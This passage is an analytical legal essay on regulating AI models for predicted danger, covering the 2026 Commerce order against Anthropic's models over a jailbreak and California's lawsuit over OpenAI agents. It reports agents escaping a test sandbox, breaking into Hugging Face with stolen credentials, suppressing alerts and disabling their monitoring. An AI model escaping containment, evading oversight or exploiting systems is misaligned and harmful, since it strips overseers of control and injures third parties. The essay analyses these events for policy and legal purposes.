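Suppose a model takes over a simulated hospital network in seven out of ten attempts. Its developer sells access to it with filters meant to block such requests, and nobody has used it in a real attack. Suppose also that a law applied each of these standards to AI models. The table orders the standards by how much an authority must show, from least to most.

| Standard | Who must show what | Step in dispute |
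|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The company must show that its product is safe | Permission to sell |
| *Pfizer* | The authority needs scientific support for the risk, but not conclusive evidence | Ban on a feed additive |
| *Ethyl* | The authority needs a rational case that the risk is significant | Gradual cut in lead |
| Benzene case | The authority must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists | Stricter workplace limit |
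| *Winter* | The party seeking the order must show that irreparable harm is likely, and that the order is fair and in the public interest | Restrictions before trial |

The order of *Pfizer* and *Ethyl* is debatable, since both courts gave officials broad discretion. An approval rule would probably keep the model off the market. The test result raises doubt, which the developer would have to remove by showing that its filters withstand determined attackers.

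Under *Pfizer*, officials could probably restrict the model as well. The simulated attacks are scientific evidence that the model has the ability, so the risk is more than conjecture. Officials would have a much weaker case if the model had failed the test and they argued only that its successor might pass.

To satisfy *Ethyl*, officials would need to show that the simulation result is evidence of danger to real hospitals. Real networks may have better defenses than the simulated one, and the filters will stop some attackers. Officials could gather partial evidence about each step, such as tests on copies of real hospital systems, records of users trying to get around the filters, and attacks that criminals have carried out with weaker models. They would then have a good chance of satisfying *Ethyl*, because an attack on hospitals could kill people. If they had only the test score, their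 case would have the missing links that Wilkey complained about.

Stevens's figures in the benzene case describe one person's chance of dying, but risk can also be measured as the chance of the whole event. Suppose officials estimate a 1 percent chance per year that the model will enable an attack that kills 1,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year, so in a country of 330 million each person's yearly risk is only about one in 33 million. That risk looks trivial, but a 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths does not. The chance of the whole event is the better measure for catastrophes, because a law against catastrophic risk exists to prevent that event. The plurality had no reason to consider which measure to use. Under either measure, officials would also have to show that their 1 percent estimate was more than a guess.

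Under *Winter*, a judge would most likely refuse to take the model off the market before trial, because the harm must be "likely" and a 1 percent chance doesn't meet that standard. The FTC's unfairness claims exclude such a harm for the same reason. Evidence that criminals had already defeated the filters and were preparing an attack could change the result. *Winter* governs federal courts, and state courts have their own rules, including those on public nuisance.

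### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Regulators of lead and benzene started from illnesses that doctors had seen at high doses, and argued about how low a dose could still cause harm. AI regulators have no such starting point, and nobody knows whether raising a model's success rate on a test from 70 to 90 percent would double the number of real attacks or leave it unchanged. Harm may also increase suddenly as models improve. If an attack has ten stages and a model can complete only nine, it may cause no damage until the next version can complete the tenth.

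Cases of leukemia accumulate, so researchers can compare exposed workers with other people. A catastrophe may happen once or never, and its absence is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance is 1 percent a year, ten years will pass without one about 90 percent of the time. Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to study, but they can estimate accident risk partly from how often pumps and valves fail. For AI misuse, much of the uncertainty is about what people will decide to do, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

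AI products also change much faster than agencies and courts act. Benzene did not change between 1928, when some experts first suspected a link to leukemia, and 1978, when OSHA lowered its limit. The EPA took almost three years to issue its lead rules, and the court took over two more years to uphold them. A developer can alter its filters overnight, so a court may rule on evidence about a product that nobody uses anymore. Officials could write rules for an ability instead of a named model, but they would still have to show that each new model has it.

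In some ways, though, AI is easier to study than lead. Wright listed the obstacles scientists had faced: effects that might take a lifetime to appear, no unexposed population for comparison, and ethical limits on experiments with a poison. Testers can run a model against a simulated network thousands of times without hurting anyone. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also record how people use it and withdraw it within hours. Stevens's idea of a moderate limit backed by monitoring may therefore suit such a model better than it suited benzene. It would not work for a model with published weights, because nobody can monitor or recall all the copies.

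## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it had a license. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials acted because they thought hostile users could get past the safeguards and use the models for hacking. They did not accuse the company of breaking a promise, which makes this the clearest case so far of an authority acting on predicted danger alone.

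### Voluntary review and the release of the models

Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

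He could hardly have imposed one, because he invoked no statute that would allow it, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out. The analysis also notes that he never defined "trusted partners" or said how long they could have exclusive access to a model. Officials reportedly cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30 to reassure the industry.

Anthropic released its two models on 9 June, before the framework existed. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted organizations, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

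The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

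The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline. Restoring the model with weaker safeguards first makes sense if the danger depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

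### How an "is-informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on what American companies may export. It usually publishes a rule listing the items that need a license, but it can instead send one company a private "is-informed" letter to notify it that a particular export now needs one. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

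Such a letter shifts the burden of proof to the company. In the disputes over lead and benzene, the agency had to justify its limit with evidence for the limit to survive in court. Under a license requirement, the company must apply and persuade officials to approve. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as the maker of an unapproved drug, except that drug law specifies what companies have to show.

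Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Officials can use either ground even if the company has not broken any commitments.

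### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers doubted that these powers covered what Lutnick had done. When someone abroad uses Fable, they send a request over the internet and get an answer back, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power.

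To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's answer as a release of the chatbot's technology. The rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, although experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

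Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy models through distillation, in which they ask a model a vast number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained about this practice. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model one either.

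*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested a theory closer to what officials feared. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include hacking tools, so a dangerous answer from Fable might itself be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs.

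The order's worldwide scope was also new. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick applied its license requirement to all foreigners, including civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for this, though it thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

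In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required.

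### The evidence of danger

Lutnick stated the risk that the regulation requires but did not explain why these models posed it. Dawn reports that his letter mentioned the risk of diversion to military intelligence, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

The concern came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

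Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had found what it believed was the underlying report and considered the flaws it described minor and already known. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried reproduced the attack code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

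Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks differ greatly in severity. It had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets an answer to one of those requests. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behavior, in thousands of hours of testing. It added that if a finding like Amazon's were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks seems impossible at present.

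These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, even though Anthropic ran them and had a great deal to lose. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Fable is built on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. A technique that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and testing it on hard ones would show whether it does. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has not said how thoroughly it checked.

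Officials may have run such tests themselves. Kessler told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. He said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body. No results had become public by then. The only reported CAISI finding does not support the order. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

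The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and relied on Anthropic to choose who could use it. Fear of foreign access might explain it, because Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But if so, a license requirement for Mythos alone would have addressed that concern and left the publicly available model online.

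### What Anthropic agreed to

Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard.

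An action based on predicted danger ended in new promises. Most of them are too vague for a court to enforce, since Anthropic did not say how early "early access" is or how much computing power it will provide. But Commerce has other ways to hold the company to them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He can still send a new letter now that the controls are gone. A breach that would carry a penalty of at most $1 million under California's SB 53 could therefore result in Anthropic's main product going offline for a few weeks.

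### Emergency step, arbitrary power or retaliation

According to Sacks, the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A short suspension for that purpose is easier to defend on weak evidence than a permanent ban, and the court in the lead case also considered how gradual the limits were. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a very critical analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, conceded that the action may have been legitimate.

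The refusal means less if Anthropic had only hours to respond. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on Friday, the day of the order. The shutdown also hurt security, because people who defend computer networks use these models too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

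Other critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. Transformer accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this order "entirely arbitrary", because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. In the letter of 26 June he said appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns.

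This criticism has the best support, and it does not depend on whether Fable was dangerous. A rival could not have learned from the order which results would trigger another one. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. If Commerce had published criteria like these, the two sides could at least have argued about whether the technique met them.

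Some people suspected that the order had little to do with safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by labeling the company a supply chain risk, telling federal agencies to stop using its products and banning defense contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge wrote that these measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later called the government's record of reasons for the measures "slim". Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the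 government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

There is also evidence against this explanation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, a different department issued the order, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days. Officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such feud with them, to restrict a model two weeks later. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The public record does not establish the motive. The earlier rulings give good reason to distrust an unexplained order against the same company, but they are not evidence of what Lutnick intended in June.

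### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, before launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Steptoe puts the group at about 20 organizations. Commerce issued no public order and cited no law.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the strongest of the models had found flaws in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself, so it did not reach the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain about such tests. But it wrote that a government access process like this should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. The administration cleared a broad launch on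 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

OpenAI agreed to the limits, but it did so two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models overnight. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he told Congress that any developer that ignores the route in Trump's executive order now knows the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

### A review framework that nobody can read

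The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August, then told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported concern that companies outside that meeting would avoid the reviews because they knew too little about them. The public cannot tell what standards a model has to meet. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the developers have to release the results or say whether a review took place. OpenAI did say that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

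The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Critics on the left and the right describe the result as licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and the Center for American Progress wrote that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

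No American law forbids releasing an unreviewed model, so the framework is not strictly a licensing system. But a developer that skips the review risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received, and that risk may be enough to make a company with hundreds of millions of users wait for permission. In some ways this is worse for developers than a licensing statute, which would normally tell them what to prove, how long officials may take and where to appeal. It is also less reliable for the public, because a developer willing to take the risk can release first and leave officials to react once people are already using the model. One bill in Congress would make approval mandatory.

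### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legal commentary at the time identified only one court challenge to the order, and it came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to annul the order and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate federal law on emergency economic powers protects from such controls.

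Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never ruled on that question, or on whether using a model counts as an export. Commerce can therefore rely on the same legal theory again, and if it again settles within three weeks, a judge may not have time to examine that theory.

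## California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on both grounds

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on both grounds. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, and that the testing is dangerous enough to be a public nuisance. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, five months before the lawsuit, it did not accuse the company of breaking any promise.

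### The Hugging Face attack and other incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 and what it called an "even more capable pre-release model", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

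OpenAI therefore does not dispute the escape or the intrusion. The figures for their scale come from Bonta's complaint, as summarized in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They took roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, or almost five a minute. An automatic monitor should have been able to notice activity at that rate.

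OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that in the preceding weeks the company had ignored or missed signs that agents were outside the sandbox and misusing other people's resources. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

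Bonta describes another incident, in June, in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

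Bonta's most striking allegation is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But Bonta's office has called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which makes the other cases sound like hacks. IBTimes UK reports that they are cases OpenAI disclosed itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The public doesn't know how many caused damage or how many tests OpenAI ran.

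### The missing SB 53 claim

Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against OpenAI's business arm and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI committed to Bonta in 2025 that the foundation's safety committee could block releases. The complaint's title page cites two California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on removing public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53, and press reports of the suit describe no claim under that law.

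This is surprising, because Bonta alleges what looks like a violation of SB 53. Headwaters Wire reports that he accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for. He may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 provides only for fines, while under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can order a company to change what it does. An SB 53 claim would also have required arguing over whether the framework's promises cover models being tested. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, which can include a violation of another statute.

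### The unfair competition claim

The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice can be fraudulent in this sense if it is likely to deceive the public, a test close to the federal one for deception. Bonta does not have to show that any customer believed OpenAI or lost money. Since 2004, however, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property themselves.

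He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models, but that hundreds of agents escaped without the company noticing. He adds that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models while it trains and experiments with them. This can be reasonable, since a test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack, but it makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important.

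OpenAI will probably rely on the exact wording of its statements. A company that says it monitors its agents has not promised that the monitoring will never fail, and even a careful company can miss an unknown flaw in a sandbox. The monitors OpenAI had left switched off are a bigger problem. If it claimed constant oversight while running tests without them, the claim may have been false whether or not any agent escaped.

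Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the misconduct. In 2023, California gave its attorney general the power to seek disgorgement under this law. The amount may be hard to calculate, because a judge would have to decide how much of OpenAI's profit came from careless testing or misleading statements about it.

The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is less than the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. If the judge instead counted every misleading communication, the total could be much larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties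 for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a whole community, such as a blocked road or explosives stored beside houses. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly to include anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people at the same time.

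In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs in San José, the California Supreme Court held that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. It is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. Finally, the state must show that the defendant caused the condition or helped to create it, but it does not need to show a broken promise. Bonta could therefore bring this claim even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety.

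As evidence, Bonta cites the attacks and what they might lead to. NPR reports that he fears cyberattacks on power grids, hospital systems, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions. He writes that it is "hardly a stretch" to think any product that relies on a computer or the internet could be at risk. The Associated Press reports that he also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

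The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A group of state attorneys general had demanded more in a letter after the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely. Bonta bears the burden of proof in court, but the attorneys general's demand would put it on OpenAI, much as drug law puts it on manufacturers.

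An order to maintain a "secure testing environment" could be too vague to enforce, like the FTC's order against LabMD, unless the judge named specific acts. For example, the order could forbid OpenAI from running agents without safeguards against hacking unless a live monitor can stop them. A short halt to some work is also feasible. Headwaters Wire reports that OpenAI itself paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

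If Bonta asks for an order before trial, he may get one more easily than the environmental groups did in the sonar case. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a California judge presumes that the public interest outweighs the defendant's if a public authority will probably prove a violation of a law that provides for injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does. OpenAI could overcome the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, but an order to switch on monitoring would hardly do that.

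### Nuisance suits over other products

California judges have accepted nuisance claims about future harm. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court found three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. They had to pay for inspecting houses and removing the hazard, which would protect children who had not yet been poisoned. The court required proof that the companies had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had such knowledge by citing its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, so a developer's candor about danger can give the state some of its evidence.

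Other courts have been more skeptical. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products, partly because a manufacturer cannot control how people use them afterwards. That reasoning threatens the Florida Attorney General's suit over ChatGPT, which asks a court to abate OpenAI's conduct as a nuisance, because ChatGPT is a product that customers already use. It threatens Bonta's case much less, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own research environment, which makes the case more like one about a leaking factory than one about a harmful product.

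For the same reason, OpenAI would struggle to deny causation. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), a California appeals court rejected claims against gun makers and distributors because nothing linked their business practices to the guns that criminals obtained. In OpenAI's case, no criminal came between the company and Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but a judge is unlikely to treat a program as an independent outsider if OpenAI started it.

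Bonta's bigger difficulty is that a nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and the known victims are a limited number of organizations. He answers that businesses, governments and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. A judge who thinks another attack is likely may accept that everyone with a connected computer already shares that burden, but one who doubts it will regard most of those people as unaffected.

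OpenAI could also defend the social value of its tests. Testing is safety work, because a developer cannot choose suitable safeguards without knowing how well its model can hack. But according to IBTimes UK, Bonta asks the court to weigh the potential harm against the value of *unsafe* testing. That comparison is fairer, because he wants OpenAI to test with better containment, and leaving a monitor off mostly saves time and money.

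### Near misses as evidence

A near miss, an event that could easily have caused grave harm but did not, can still support the deception claim, which hardly depends on how much harm the incidents did. OpenAI's failure to notice a two-and-a-half-day attack is evidence against a claim of constant oversight even if the agents took nothing of value, and one such incident may be enough to refute it.

For the nuisance claim, the incidents are evidence of what may happen next. In a catastrophic escape, agents would have to leave the sandbox, go unnoticed, break into an outside system and do severe damage there. The first three steps happened in July, so a judge could not dismiss them as speculation, the way Judge Donato dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link. The last step, severe damage, is still a forecast. An attack on a power grid may require different skills from an attack on Hugging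 Face, and the agents would need a reason to choose that target.

In 2023, private plaintiffs sued OpenAI and asked a court to temporarily freeze commercial access to its products and their further development. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they cited a survey in which over half of AI experts saw at least a 10 percent chance that the technology would kill everyone. Bonta, by contrast, can rely on a record of events, and he seeks more modest changes.

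OpenAI lost control more than 80 times without a catastrophe. That record is consistent with a risk near zero, but it cannot rule out a risk of almost 3.7 percent per incident. If each loss of control had a 3.7 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, OpenAI would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 80 of them without one. This calculation assumes that the incidents were equally risky and independent, which they probably were not.

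The 1986 Challenger disaster is a reason not to take comfort from such a record. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and NASA managers took the safe landings as a sign that the damage was tolerable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. The damaged seals were evidence that the design was failing, despite the safe landings. Similarly, the July attack is good evidence that OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring failed, but much weaker evidence of how much damage the next failure would do.

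OpenAI can reply that it has since fixed the problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that it promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and quicker intervention. This matters to both claims because California courts normally refuse an injunction over past conduct unless it will probably recur. Bonta can win penalties for deception by proving what OpenAI said and did, but to have its testing changed he must also show what it is likely to do in future. The disclosure that agents disabled their own monitoring may be his best evidence that the problem persists, especially if they did so after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards.

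### OpenAI's reply and the complaint of obstruction

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem all major AI developers have found. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected, according to The Vanguard USA.

He is right that the problem is wider, as NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four advocacy groups have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition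 Law* (2026).

Being singled out is a weak legal defense, because an authority is usually allowed to act against one company first, and a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few other owners supplied them. The argument may help Bonta, because if every major developer has trouble containing its agents, another escape is more likely. It is stronger as a criticism of the remedy, since an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to test as before. A statute such as the one OpenAI asked California for in August would cover them all.

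Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". He says it handed over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*), though he also says the figure of more than 80 came from the company. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to.

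Bonta cites obstruction by OpenAI to support his case about danger, though it is not a separate claim in the suit. He argues that nobody can know the risk of future harm because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". A judge should be wary of treating missing documents as proof of danger, because a company that expects a lawsuit has other reasons to say little. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence about how its agents behave, and an authority needs that evidence to prove danger. The lawsuit should help, because it gives Bonta the right to demand documents and testimony under a judge's supervision.

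Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter about a week after filing, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. By early December, no ruling or formal answer from OpenAI was public. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and OpenAI may respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. The judge could then dismiss the nuisance claim but let the deception claim continue.

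## What tests can establish about a model's capabilities

A court or agency judging predicted danger will usually look first at a capability evaluation. In the dispute over leaded gasoline, the judges asked how lead got from the fuel tank into people's blood. The corresponding question for an AI model is how the capability measured by a test could lead to an attack on someone. Each step in that reasoning can introduce errors that make a harmless model look dangerous or hide a real danger.

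### From the test task to real danger

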